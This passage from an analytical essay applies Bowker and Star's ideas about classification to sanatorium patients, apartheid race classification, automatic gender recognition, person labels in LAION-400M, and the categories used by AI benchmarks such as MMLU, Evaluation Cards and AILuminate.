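The model is a diagram, and nobody has measured what its lines represent. Some of its most striking evidence comes from Mann's novel, in which a woman who has spent most of her life in the sanatorium fakes a fever by dipping her thermometer in tea. The staff then give her a thermometer without marks, which only a doctor with a measuring stick can read. The scene illustrates the loss of control over one's own measurements well, but it can't show how often that happened.

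The disease itself also caused much of the patients' distress. No doctor could be sure when a case had become inactive, and better categories would not have changed that. But Roth found that where the staff took the classification seriously and applied it consistently, patients knew almost to the day when they would get their next privilege. The "ungraded school room" was a hospital where people paid little attention to the groups. So loose categories seem to have troubled these patients more than strict ones.

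### Race classification in South Africa

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required an official, the Director, to classify everyone as white, coloured or native. Polity's *Who is entitled to determine the race of a person* (2015) reprints its wording. The Act defined a coloured person as one who was neither white nor a native, which made coloured a residual category in law. About a million people were in it. Other legislation added a category for Indians, according to Overcoming Apartheid's *Racial Classification*. In practice the state used four main groups, which were white, Asian, coloured and black African.

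The label determined where people could live, what work they could do, which schools they could attend and which ambulance could pick them up. It could also depend on other people's labels. The South African History Archive, in *An appalling "science"*, explains that under the law on residential areas, a woman who married or lived with a man from another group counted as a member of his group. If the man was white, he counted as a member of her group instead, and had to be reclassified before he could live in her area.

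Bowker and Star describe how officials decided doubtful cases, starting with the boxes that people had ticked in the 1951 census. At first the reclassification board considered a person's appearance and "general acceptance and repute" rather than descent, presumably because nearly all white South Africans had some black African ancestry. Officials pushed a pencil into people's hair to see whether it stayed, and sometimes used combs. They felt earlobes, on the theory that black Africans had softer ones. They asked people whether they slept on the floor or in a bed, and barbers testified about the texture of their customers' hair. One observer in the 1950s estimated that an investigation took about twelve minutes.

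Bowker and Star identify two kinds of sorting here. The kind they call Aristotelian uses a list of conditions that a thing either meets or does not, while prototypical sorting uses resemblance to a typical example. The law required the certainty of Aristotelian sorting, but officials mostly sorted by prototype and could switch to whichever method suited them. Opponents could exploit this too. David Wong was born in China to Chinese parents and lived in a white neighbourhood of Durban. His neighbours swore that they accepted him as white, and he received a white identity card, after which Parliament changed the law.

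Anyone who objected to a classification had thirty days to appeal, and the average wait was fourteen months. During that time, a child seeking reclassification as white could not attend a white school, but enrolling at a coloured school might count as evidence that she was coloured. For this reason, one Cape Town girl studied by correspondence for eight years. Her sister postponed her marriage to a white man, and the family agreed to commit suicide if they lost. A stranger who read about them in a newspaper lent them 500 rand for an appeal, which they won.

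More than 100,000 people appealed formally, and most failed. The yearly figures that Bowker and Star quote are consistent with this. The highest is 997 reclassifications, in 1981–82, and forty years at that rate would total fewer than 40,000. Courts sided with applicants much more often than the board did. By 1967, they had upheld the board's decision in only one of the ten reported cases that were decided on the merits. These cases were probably stronger than most, and the applicants had found the money to go to court.

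In 1968 officials reclassified 227 people into a more privileged group, all at their own request. Of the 38 they moved into a less privileged group, only four had asked to move.

Sandra Laing was the daughter of white parents and went to a white boarding school. In 1966, when she was ten, officials reclassified her as coloured because of her brown skin, and the school expelled her. She could legally live with her parents only as a registered servant. Her parents refused to tell her what was happening. Each morning she put on her school uniform, sat around the house and waited.

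Her parents appealed, and after two years she was classified as white again. But other parents at the white schools still did not want their children in class with her. She later broke with her family and lived with a black man. The label "white", which she had needed to stay at school, now made it illegal for the couple to live together, so she applied for another reclassification. At 36 she told the *New York Times* that her life was over.

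### Five questions about a label

To compare such cases with milder ones, Bowker and Star call the tie between a category and a person a "filiation". They connect the word with the French *fil*, a thread, and describe several ways these threads differ. These differences can be turned into questions.

Bowker and Star ask how tightly a label is tied to a person. Age and gender are tightly attached, while a place in a queue lasts a few minutes. They also ask how much of the person's life the label affects, how many people recognise it, and who controls it. People who take an intelligence test, for example, have no say in a measure that others designed at a distance. The remaining questions are whether the label conflicts with the person's other labels and whether anyone can undo it. In Sandra Laing's case every answer was bad, though how far a label can be undone is a matter of degree. Vic Wilkinson,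 a jazz musician from Cape Town, went through five racial classifications, the last of which allowed him to live with his wife and children.

In an invented example, a woman joins a gym and uploads a photograph of herself in her garden. One program labels her "male", and the gym uses the label to decide which changing room her pass opens. Another program tags the photograph "gardening".

| Question | "Male" | "Gardening" |
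|---|---|---|
| How tight is the tie? | It stays on her membership record | It belongs to one photograph |
| How far does it go? | To the changing rooms, and to any company that receives the record | To the app's search page |
| Who controls it? | The program's makers and the gym | She does, if the app lets her edit tags |
| Does it conflict with other labels? | Yes, with her own account and perhaps her passport | No, the photograph can also have the tag "roses" |
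| Can anyone undo it? | Staff can, if the gym has a procedure | She can delete it |

Most of these answers depend on what people do with the label. If a shop's camera guessed the gender of passers-by and kept only the daily totals, a wrong guess would hardly affect anyone. But the tag "gardening" could harm the woman if an insurer paying her disability pension searched her photographs and treated it as evidence that she could bend and dig.

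The questions are useful as a list of facts to collect before anyone calls a label harmless, but they do not produce a score. For example, a label that lasts a day can be worse than a permanent one if the person labelled needs an ambulance that day.

### Programs that guess gender

With these concerns in mind, researchers have studied automatic gender recognition, which guesses a person's gender from a photograph or video. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined how the field defined gender. The study covered 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences, and 12 human–computer interaction papers that used the technology.

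Keyes checked each paper for three assumptions: that there are only two genders, that a person's gender cannot change, and that it shows in the body. Each assumption excludes some transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. Some transgender people are men or women, and others are non-binary, meaning that neither word fits them.

According to Privacy International's summary of the results, *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90 per cent of the papers assumed two genders and more than 70 per cent assumed that gender is fixed. Of those specifically about gender, more than 80 per cent treated it as purely physical. A later review suggests that the field changed slowly. In *From language to algorithm*, Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024) looked at 50 papers on facial and gender recognition and found seven that considered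 trans and non-binary people.

These reviews show what researchers assumed, but not what happened to the people labelled. Keyes found proposed uses with obvious risks, such as an alarm that would sound when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom or changing room, but in 2018 many commercial applications were little more than prototypes.

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined ten services for analysing faces or labelling images that companies were already selling to software developers. They tested five of them on 2,450 faces from Instagram, using the genders people had given themselves in hashtags. The face-analysis services did consistently worse on trans people, and none could classify anyone as non-binary.

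The College Fix's *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex not gender identity* reports that there were 350 images for each hashtag, which implies seven groups. On average, the systems correctly classified 98 per cent of men and women who were not trans, and misclassified roughly 30 per cent of trans men. Half of the systems also labelled Scheuerman, who has long hair, a woman. The article objects that gender identity is an inner condition that nobody can necessarily see, and asks how a company could design software to detect it. The question is reasonable, but it is also a good argument against selling software marketed as able to read gender from faces.

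The study includes two kinds of failure. A program that calls a trans man a woman has the right label available but does not use it. The right label was also available in the best-known result in this field. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) recounts that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men. More photographs of dark-skinned women in the training data might reduce that error. But a program limited to "male" and "female" has no right label for a non-binary person, so it is wrong every time, however good its training data.

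Adding a third label would remove the formal obstacle, but the program would still have to guess gender from a face. *Fairness through Feedback* treats gender as a matter of self-determination, and therefore considers how the program relates to the people it classifies. Feedback would give those people some control over the label and a way to undo it. This works only if they find out about the label and every company with a copy of it accepts the correction. A service that can ask people their gender may also have no need to guess it.

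### Labels for 200 million pictures of people

Race labels are even less settled. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) studied how consistently computer vision uses racial categories. A more recent data set illustrates the difficulty. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a collection of 400 million captioned web images that developers use to train image models. They wanted to know how much of the models' bias comes from the data.

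The collection was too large to label by hand, so Girrbach and colleagues used a program to find and cut out the people in the images, discarding those too small to judge. Three AI models then labelled gender in a sample of three million cut-outs as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers mostly kept only examples on which all three models agreed. They trained a classifier on 80,000 of these and ran it on the whole collection, which produced 199,931,986 gender labels. They did the same for race, with seven groups and "unclear".

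The gender classifier labelled 97.2 per cent of its test examples correctly, but these came from the same selected set, which already excluded most of the people who were hard for the three models to classify. Its accuracy on two other data sets was 95 and 90 per cent.

Two people hand-labelled 648 of the images for race. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the eight labels were equally common, they would have disagreed on about three images in ten. The classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.638. By this test, it imitated a human annotator well, but its labels are no more reliable than the annotators' own.

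People whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as expected in images whose captions contained words for crime. Those labelled Black appeared 51 per cent more often than expected, and men 57 per cent more often. Girrbach and colleagues also compared how often words for social roles, such as "sailor", appeared with pictures of women or men. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in gender bias between words in two kinds of image model, CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

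In an appendix, Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that using only two gender categories contributes to the erasure of non-binary people in AI data sets and models. They call this a necessary limitation because pictures give too few clues. They add that human annotators of another data set used "nonbinary" for under 1 per cent of people. That figure shows how rarely annotators choose the label, but it is weak evidence of how many non-binary people are in the pictures. The researchers also cite Khan and Fu, and a 2020 study of image databases led by Scheuerman, for the point that racial labels erase identities that do not fit them.

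Girrbach and colleagues' choice of labels is defensible for their main purpose. A model that learns stereotypes from pictures learns them from how people look to others, so perceived gender is the relevant measure. But the labels cannot show how the models treat non-binary people. Captions might help with this. Girrbach and colleagues mention an earlier study of the same collection that looked at how often words for queer identities appeared with sexualised content, which does not require guessing anyone's gender from a picture.

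The people in the photographs probably don't know they have been labelled, and they have no obvious way to correct the labels. Girrbach and colleagues release the gender and race labels only on request and say that nobody should use them for surveillance or profiling. But they make their automatic descriptions of each person public, and some of the examples they print begin by calling the person "a woman". Anyone could recover many of the withheld gender labels by searching for such words. Still, there is no evidence so far that a label in this collection has affected the life of anyone in it. The study leaves some people out, but that alone is not torque. Using a program to guess voters' race from their names is not torque either, so long as the guesses stay in a research file.

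### How far the comparison with apartheid goes

Scheuerman and colleagues use the word "torque" for what may happen to people whom gender classifiers cannot recognise. Their use of the word suggests a comparison with apartheid South Africa. Bowker and Star encourage such comparisons, calling apartheid an extreme case but one that relates directly to every information system that attaches categories to people.

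Machine classifiers do resemble apartheid race classification in forcing people into a fixed set of categories. In 1983 a newborn baby was abandoned on the steps of a Johannesburg hospital. The law defined race partly by general acceptance, but the baby had no community that could vouch for hers. A newspaper reported that her flat nose and wavy hair might decide her classification. A gender classifier with two labels works under a similar constraint when it has only a face to go on, because it still has to return one of the two.

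Appealing against a label can also harm people in similar ways. An informer reported one South African, Mr A, who then had to prove that he was white. He said the worst part was that trying to prove it suggested there was some doubt. A trans woman who complains that a gym's camera has misread her may have to tell a stranger at the desk that she is trans, which she might have preferred to keep private.

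Other features of the South African case do not carry over. The state enforced its labels with police and prisons, whereas a commercial gender label has no such force by itself, though it would gain some if a border agency used it. Someone whom one company's program mislabels can often go to another company, whose program may give a different label, as the programs did for Scheuerman. South African authorities sometimes disagreed too, but this could make things worse for the person being classified. Bowker and Star report that until 1963 the Superintendent-General of Schools did not have to follow the Director's classifications, and that principals in Cape Town often rejected darker-skinned children who had white identity cards. A company's label may be harder to contest in one respect. South Africans could appeal to a board, though it behaved badly, and to the courts, but someone labelled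 by a company may have no office to appeal to.

Most victims of apartheid were not borderline cases. Black South Africans had to carry passbooks, and most suffered under a classification that nobody disputed. A man known as D.L. went to prison on a charge of removing pages from his passbook, and then could not find work because of his record. A friend discovered that the printers had left the pages out, but D.L. still had to go to the Supreme Court to clear his name. Nobody questioned his racial label, so a more accurate method of classifying people would not have helped him.

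Torque is therefore a poor measure of the harm a classification does. It describes a conflict between people's lives and their categories, so it can miss people whose category fits them and is used to oppress them. Automatic gender labels could also harm people they fit. If an employer showed its better-paid vacancies only to people whom a program labelled male, most of the women who lost out would have been labelled correctly.

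### Telling torque from a classification error

An error is a mismatch between a label and some accepted answer, so one photograph is enough to show it. Showing torque takes different evidence because torque happens to a person over time.

Researchers can look for repeated errors on the same people, which an error rate doesn't show. Suppose a gym controls entry with a program that misreads 30 per cent of photographs of trans men. If the errors are random, each man has a 97 per cent chance of being misread at least once in ten visits (1 − 0.7¹⁰), but he can usually get in by trying again. If the program always misreads the same faces, 30 per cent of the men are locked out every time and the rest never have trouble. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the second is much more likely to cause torque. A researcher would need many photographs of each person to tell the two cases apart.

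The label also has to interfere with something in the person's life, such as school for Sandra Laing or going home for Roth's patients. An investigator would have to find out what each organisation did after receiving the label, and whether the person could have gone elsewhere.

People's attempts to adapt to a label are further evidence of its effects. In Cape Town, coloured people who hoped to pass as white switched from Afrikaans to English and made new friends. Darker relatives who stared into shop windows to avoid greeting them in the street became known as "window lookers". Such evidence shows harm even when the official record contains no dispute. For a gender classifier, the equivalent might be people who change their hair or clothes before going through a gate, or who stop using the building.

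It is also useful to check whether the trouble ends when someone corrects the label. If it does, it may have been a simple error with unpleasant results. Sandra Laing's trouble continued after the correction. Jane-Anne Pepler's record was always right by the state's own rules. She came from a family that had always counted as white, but her skin turned brown after surgeons removed her adrenal glands when she was fifteen, and some of her school friends stopped speaking to her. So torque can occur without any error in the official classification, when other people apply the same categories by eye.

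Finally, the classification itself has to cause the strain. Tuberculosis patients would have been frightened under any system, so the comparison between Roth's hospitals is valuable. For automatic gender recognition, a similar study would compare trans people's experiences at buildings with cameras and buildings with human guards. If the guards turned away as many people as the cameras did, replacing the program would do little good.

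The studies of gender and race labels on images did not collect this kind of evidence. Scheuerman and colleagues cite interviews in which trans people expressed widespread concern about automatic gender recognition. These interviews are a good reason to investigate, but they were about what people expected of the technology. A study of torque would have to follow people who use such a system, perhaps for a year, and record each label they received, what it stopped them from doing and how long it took to correct.

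## Reading the categories of benchmarks

Benchmark categories sort test questions, so they rarely put anyone under the kind of strain that Sandra Laing lived with. They affect people less directly, by determining which scores are available. Companies and regulators consult these scores when they decide which AI systems to release, buy or allow.

### Benchmarks as standards

Popular benchmarks are standards in Bowker and Star's sense. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the best known, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, usually called MMLU. Its questions, accepted answers and scoring rule let any laboratory produce a score that others will recognise, and they divide good results from bad. Researchers were still running experiments on it in 2026.

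Benchmarks are also hard to replace, because a better one starts without any past scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that gathers about 102,000 published test results for 635 benchmarks. The site has results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Anyone who changed the questions now would have to test those models again or stop comparing new models with them. Regrouping the existing questions would take less work, but it requires each model's answers to individual questions, which a table of averages does not include.

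The way the tests are run is much less standardised than the questions. Of the results on the website, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the maximum length of an answer or the amount of randomness in it. Three organisations' scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. Laboratories that use the same benchmark name and headings may still be measuring in different ways.

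### How headings change a ranking

Most readers of a benchmark see an overall average and a few subtotals. Abilities that share a heading are combined into one subtotal, so readers can't see how a model did on each. The headings can also change the overall average. If a benchmark has H headings that count equally, each question under a heading with n questions has a weight of 1/(H × n), so a question counts for less under a heading with more questions.

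In an invented example, a magazine tests two gardening assistants with 100 questions on each of five topics. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Topic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 90 | 78 |
| Watering | 88 | 78 |
| Soil | 86 | 78 |
| Pests | 70 | 78 |
| Poisonous plants | 60 | 80 |
| Average of the five headings | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| Average with the first three merged as "plant care" | 72.7 | 78.7 |
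| Average with the last two merged as "garden problems" | 82.3 | 78.3 |

Model A wins narrowly with five headings. If the magazine keeps the same answers but merges pruning, watering and soil into one heading, each question on those topics counts a third as much as a question on pests, and model B wins by six points. If it merges pests and poisonous plants instead, model A wins by four points, and its score of 60 on poisonous plants is reported only as part of a combined score of 65.

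The magazine could avoid this by averaging over questions. The overall score would then depend on the number of questions on each topic rather than on the headings, and somebody has to choose that number too.

A reader can examine a real benchmark taxonomy in five steps.

1. List the headings, including subheadings and anything called "other" or "general".
2. Find out where each heading came from.
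3. Count the questions under each.
4. Recompute the average with another reasonable grouping or weighting.
5. Look for abilities or harms that have no heading.

The word "reasonable" in the fourth step matters because, unless one model is at least as good as the other under every heading, each model will rank first under some set of weights. A reversal is therefore interesting only if somebody might want the weights that produce it.

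### MMLU's subject groups

Hendrycks and colleagues put 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects under science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 13 under humanities, 12 under social science and 13 under "Other". They remark that 57 is also the number of Atari games researchers use to test game-playing programs.

Students collected the questions from free material online, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing examination. What was available also affected the headings, because a subject went into "Other" if it did not fit neatly into the other three groups or if there were not thousands of free questions about it. The second reason has nothing to do with what a subject is about, so "Other" holds subjects left over for two different reasons, as some residual categories on forms do.

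Seven of the 13 subjects in "Other" concern health, including professional medicine, and four concern business. The remaining two are global facts and "miscellaneous", which has questions on agriculture, rough estimation and pop culture. A hospital choosing a model would find medicine under "Other" but anatomy under STEM. Public relations is listed under social sciences, while marketing and management are under "Other".

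The humanities group has three subjects on law and none on literature, music or art. A good humanities score is therefore no evidence that a model can discuss a poem.

Every subject has at least 100 test questions and the average is 247, so some subjects are far larger than others. Hendrycks and colleagues give larger subjects more weight in their overall average. This weighting changes the order of two versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that came in four sizes. The smallest version scored 25.9 per cent overall and the second largest 26.0, but if the four groups of subjects count equally, the smallest scores 26.4 and the second largest 25.9. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, and guessing gives 25 per cent, so these scores are not a good basis for choosing a model. UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained to answer questions, beat the largest GPT-3 in all four groups, so no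 weighting of the groups could reverse that result.

The averages hide wide differences between subjects. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent overall, but 69 per cent on US foreign policy and 26 per cent on college chemistry.

Other developers adopted the four groups along with the questions. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023), a paper about a small language model, reports MMLU scores under the same headings, following an earlier paper by other researchers. *BTLM-3B-8K* misnames the benchmark, calling it "multilingual" instead of "multitask", but keeps the group "Other", which was the model's best.

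### "None of the above"

The four answers to each MMLU question are another set of categories. A model has to choose one, and only about 2.5 per cent of the questions include "none of the above". The benchmark therefore has no heading for the ability to notice that every answer is wrong, and this ability hardly affects the score.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested this ability in 28 language models. They used GPT-4o to find questions with a single exact answer. In one version of the test, "none of the above" replaced the right answer and so became correct. In another, it replaced a wrong answer.

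The ranking of the models hardly changed when "none of the above" was a wrong answer, but scores fell by 30 to 50 per cent in most cases when it was the correct one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, dropped from 90.8 to 65.7 per cent, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1 to 60.3.

The effect varied greatly within the "Other" group, which had the two largest falls, 66.3 per cent for business ethics and 61.3 per cent for human ageing, but also a fall of only 28 per cent for global facts. (The paper's summary gives 48.1 per cent for business ethics, with no explanation of the difference.) The effect on mathematics was small, probably because a model can work out the answer first and then look for it among the options.

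Tam and colleagues conclude that models lack the ability to reject all the answers offered. This is partly right, but some of the fall may come from the questions. In business ethics, the second-best answer may still be defensible after the best one is removed. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such cases, but in a sample of 200 questions people agreed with GPT-4o's choices only 72.4 per cent of the time. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for this comparison, which must be a mistake because kappa cannot be higher than the raw agreement.

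People also find these questions difficult. Tam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61 to 42 per cent when "none of the above" was the right answer. This drop of about a third is similar to Gemini's.

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, found a larger effect in three small open models. They replaced the right answers to 1,000 MMLU questions with "No Answer", and accuracy fell from 60.2 to 17.1 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Their models had to answer at once, while Tam and colleagues let theirs reason first. The wording may also have contributed, since "No Answer" could mean leaving the question blank. Tam and colleagues found that one small model got 32 per cent right with "None of the above" but 13 per cent with "Answer not found". Neither experiment included the leading models of late 2026,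 so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

The experiments show that a score of 90 on MMLU measures the ability to pick the best of four answers when one of them is right. This is still useful, but a doctor consulting a model about a patient does not give it four diagnoses that are certain to include the correct one.

### Eighteen categories assigned by name

Evaluation Cards, the website of published results, has a taxonomy one level up that classifies whole benchmarks. Its makers wanted visitors to be able to filter the 635 benchmarks by topic, so they took 18 categories from a 2025 survey of benchmarks and had Claude Haiku 4.5 assign one or more to each benchmark. The model received only the benchmarks' names, in batches of 50.

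A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. Haiku put JudgeBench, which tests how well language models judge other models' answers, under law. It put LLM-Stats, which collects results from other benchmarks, under mathematics. Avijit Ghosh and colleagues inspected all the assignments and changed 17, or less than 3 per cent. They left four more as doubtful, including CloningScenarios, which may or may not be about safety. The low number of corrections is weak evidence that the assignments are accurate, because a reviewer who does not know a benchmark must also rely on its name.

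The published counts do not add up either. The team drew 518 benchmarks from one source and 37 from another, then merged 15 pairs of duplicates. That leaves 540 benchmarks, but the paper reports 635.

After first looking at the results, the team added two rules to Haiku's instructions. One concerned names with words such as "agent" or "Android". The other reserved "safety" for benchmarks that explicitly test whether a model avoids harm, detects toxic language or resists attempts to make it misbehave. Benchmarks of alignment and answer quality had to go under "applied reasoning" or "general", so AlignBench moved out of safety, where Haiku had filed it.

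A good argument for the rule is that "alignment" in a benchmark's name often means only that the model gives answers people like, so a broad safety category would let developers count ordinary helpfulness as safety. But the team did not apply the rule consistently. It added the safety label by hand to four cybersecurity benchmarks, at least some of them hacking contests in which a model scores by breaking into systems. Averaging the scores under "safety" would therefore combine tests of avoiding harm, where a high score is reassuring, with hacking contests, where it may be a reason for concern.

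The rule also affects one of the paper's findings. Only 0.8 per cent of results on safety benchmarks came solely from the model's own developer, compared with 12.5 per cent on "general" benchmarks. If there were 1,000 safety results, eight would come from developers alone. If the team then moved 200 results back from "general", and 25 of those (12.5 per cent) came from developers alone, the safety share would rise to 33 in 1,200, or 2.8 per cent. Safety would still have more independent testing, but by a smaller margin.

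This taxonomy has separate categories for law and finance but none for medicine. PathMCQA, a pathology test, is under natural sciences and knowledge. The taxonomy also has no category for bias or for languages other than English. It has two residual categories, "general" and "other".

Avijit Ghosh and colleagues call the categories a first attempt and plan to compare them with other taxonomies. They acknowledge that their choices about what to report could become entrenched, and that people tend to stay with whatever system others already use. Their website also helps readers break down averages by tracing each score through up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH refers to one organisation's test on one subset of MATH-500.

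### Twelve hazards

AILuminate tests whether chatbots give dangerous or illegal answers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) present the benchmark's first full version in *AILuminate*. (The first author, Shaona Ghosh, is not the Ghosh of Evaluation Cards.) MLCommons, a non-profit association for AI benchmarks, developed this version with the AI Verify Foundation. The benchmark sorts hazards into three groups.

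| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Intellectual property; defamation; non-violent crimes; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Specialised advice (elections, finance, health, law); sexual content |

An MLCommons working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. The paper's contributors include academics, people from non-profits, and employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which make their own models. Shaona Ghosh and colleagues list the lack of a public comment period as a limitation.

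Each hazard has 1,000 prompts in the official test, so all twelve count equally. A chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that break the rules. The top grade requires a score of 0.1 per cent or less. The other grades depend on the ratio of the chatbot's score to that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor".

Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 1 per cent of its answers under every hazard. A chatbot that gives 120 bad answers to the 12,000 prompts also scores 1 per cent and gets an overall grade of "Good". If all 120 are answers to prompts about suicide, it fails 12 per cent of those prompts, and its grade for that hazard is "Poor". AILuminate publishes grades for each hazard, so a careful buyer could discover this, but the overall grade is meant for people without technical knowledge who are deciding whether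 to buy or release a system.

Counting the hazards equally gives help with making nerve gas the same weight as a stock tip without a disclaimer. Counting the three groups equally would be worse, because the weight of each contextual hazard would rise from 1/12 to 1/6, while that of each physical hazard would fall to 1/15. A buyer who cares mostly about weapons would need a different weighting.

A category's name can also suggest that the scoring measures more than it does. Under "specialised advice", annotators check whether an answer contains a disclaimer and ignore whether the answer is true. So wrong medical advice passes if it ends by recommending a doctor, and the correct opening hours of a polling station fail if they come without a warning or link. The rule is easy to apply consistently because annotators do not need medical training. But someone who saw a high grade for health advice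 could easily think it measured whether the advice was medically correct.

AILuminate assigns each answer to the hazard of the prompt that produced it. If a chatbot responds to a prompt about defamation by explaining how to commit fraud, the failure counts under defamation.

Shaona Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover bias or environmental impact, and that it has no expert attackers or long conversations. Its prompts and rules follow American English and American norms, although the taxonomy is meant for use worldwide. The taxonomy also has no category for harm that an AI system does on its own initiative while carrying out a task, which a test of one prompt and one written reply could hardly measure.

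### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors criticised treating particular benchmarks as measures of general ability. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, cite them for the point that many benchmarks test abstract abilities on artificial tasks, far from the settings they are supposed to represent. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MMLU measured "arbitrary real-world text understanding". Its 57 subjects do not support such a broad description.

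More recent work uses concepts from psychology. A construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or reasoning ability, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies several forms of construct validity to language models. A test has face validity if it looks suitable, and content validity if its tasks represent every important part of the construct. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of tests for similar things, and discriminant validity if they differ from those of tests for other things.

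*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses agreement between tests with a latent factor model. In its simplest form, the score of model i on benchmark j is

x_ij = λ_j f_i + e_ij

where f_i is the model's underlying ability, λ_j measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and e_ij is everything else that affects the score. If the scores and the ability are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their λ values. Two mathematics tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If the observed correlation is close to zero, at least one of them is probably not measuring mathematical ability. If both correlate just as highly with a history test, they may be measuring something broader. That is a real danger with language models, because newer and larger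 ones tend to improve at everything.

Validity tests catch faults that a history of the categories would miss. Reading about MMLU's origins, for example, would not have revealed that Gemini's score falls by 30 points when the right answer is missing. Validity tests can also show that a heading is unnecessary. If models' scores in the humanities and social science always rose and fell together, separate subtotals would add little.

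Bowker and Star's approach is better at finding what nobody set out to measure. Perfectly valid tests for all twelve of AILuminate's hazards would still not detect bias. Their approach also explains why medicine is under "Other" in MMLU, which correlations cannot. The two approaches overlap on content validity, because someone has to decide which parts of a construct matter before anyone can check whether the test includes them.

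Convergence in Bowker and Star's sense could even produce convergent validity. If every maker of mathematics tests copies the same kind of problem, and developers train their models on it, scores on the tests will agree whether or not the tests measure mathematical ability in general.

Rystrøm and colleagues combined the two approaches. They based their criteria on what public offices need from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and checked more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks against them. A benchmark had to use realistic, interdependent tasks, concern public-sector work, and report both cost and fairness. None met all the criteria. Only 20.7 per cent of the papers reported cost, 1.9 per cent reported fairness, and a single paper reported both.

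A language model did most of the classifying, and the human annotators who checked a sample agreed only moderately with one another about fairness. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but fairness is probably still uncommon among the benchmarks. A benchmark for debugging software can reasonably leave fairness out, since it may have no groups of people to compare. The omission becomes a problem when an office uses that benchmark to choose a system for handling benefit claims.

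### Whether developers build towards the headings

If developers train their models to do well in a benchmark's existing categories, the models will have the same gaps as the benchmark. Rystrøm and colleagues write that much machine-learning research aims at high scores on the most popular benchmarks. This is plausible, but they cite another paper for the claim and do not measure it themselves.

Several experiments have tested whether such training works. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to improve scores in professional law, one of MMLU's hardest subjects at the time, by training a small model on about 2,000 extra law questions. It reached 32.8 per cent, and further training on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised this only to 36.1 per cent.

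Tam and colleagues had more success with "none of the above". They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on pairs of better and worse answers to such questions. Its score when "none of the above" was right rose from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent, and its score on ordinary questions stayed about the same. The gain also carried over to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But when "none of the above" was wrong, the model's score fell from 64.1 to 54.7 per cent, so it had partly learned to choose that answer more often. A developer who wanted a good score in a new category like this could probably get one, with some loss elsewhere.

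Whether developers do this is harder to establish. Model scores on MMLU have risen greatly since 2020, but general progress would have raised them too. Developers may also choose which results to publish without changing how they train models. The figures from Evaluation Cards on who reports which benchmarks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

MLCommons evidently expects some developers to train for its test. It keeps the official prompts and the details of the programs that judge the answers secret, and gives developers a separate practice set. Both sets are drawn at random from the same pool of prompts, so comparing a chatbot's results on the two sets could provide evidence of such training. If a chatbot breaks the rules on 0.6 per cent of the 12,000 practice prompts and 1.0 per cent of the 12,000 official ones, the gap is more than three times its standard error. Chance would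 rarely produce a gap that large, so the developer has probably fitted the model to the practice prompts.

The comparison would not detect a developer who trained a model to resist all twelve hazards generally, because the model's scores would improve equally on both sets. To detect this, researchers would need to measure a harm that has no category in the taxonomy. MLCommons was already working on one possible measure, which uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender. If developers build models to do well on the taxonomy's categories, models released after it appeared should have improved faster on the twelve hazards than on those pairs, and this gap should be wider than among earlier models.

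## Finding the categories when a system has no fixed list of labels

AILuminate's list of twelve hazards is public, but many AI systems have no such list. A music service can suggest songs by comparing listeners with one another, without sorting them into named types, and a chatbot can describe a photograph in whatever words fit. If nobody drew up any categories, there seems to be nothing to examine with Bowker and Star's method.

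### The case that the analysis has aged

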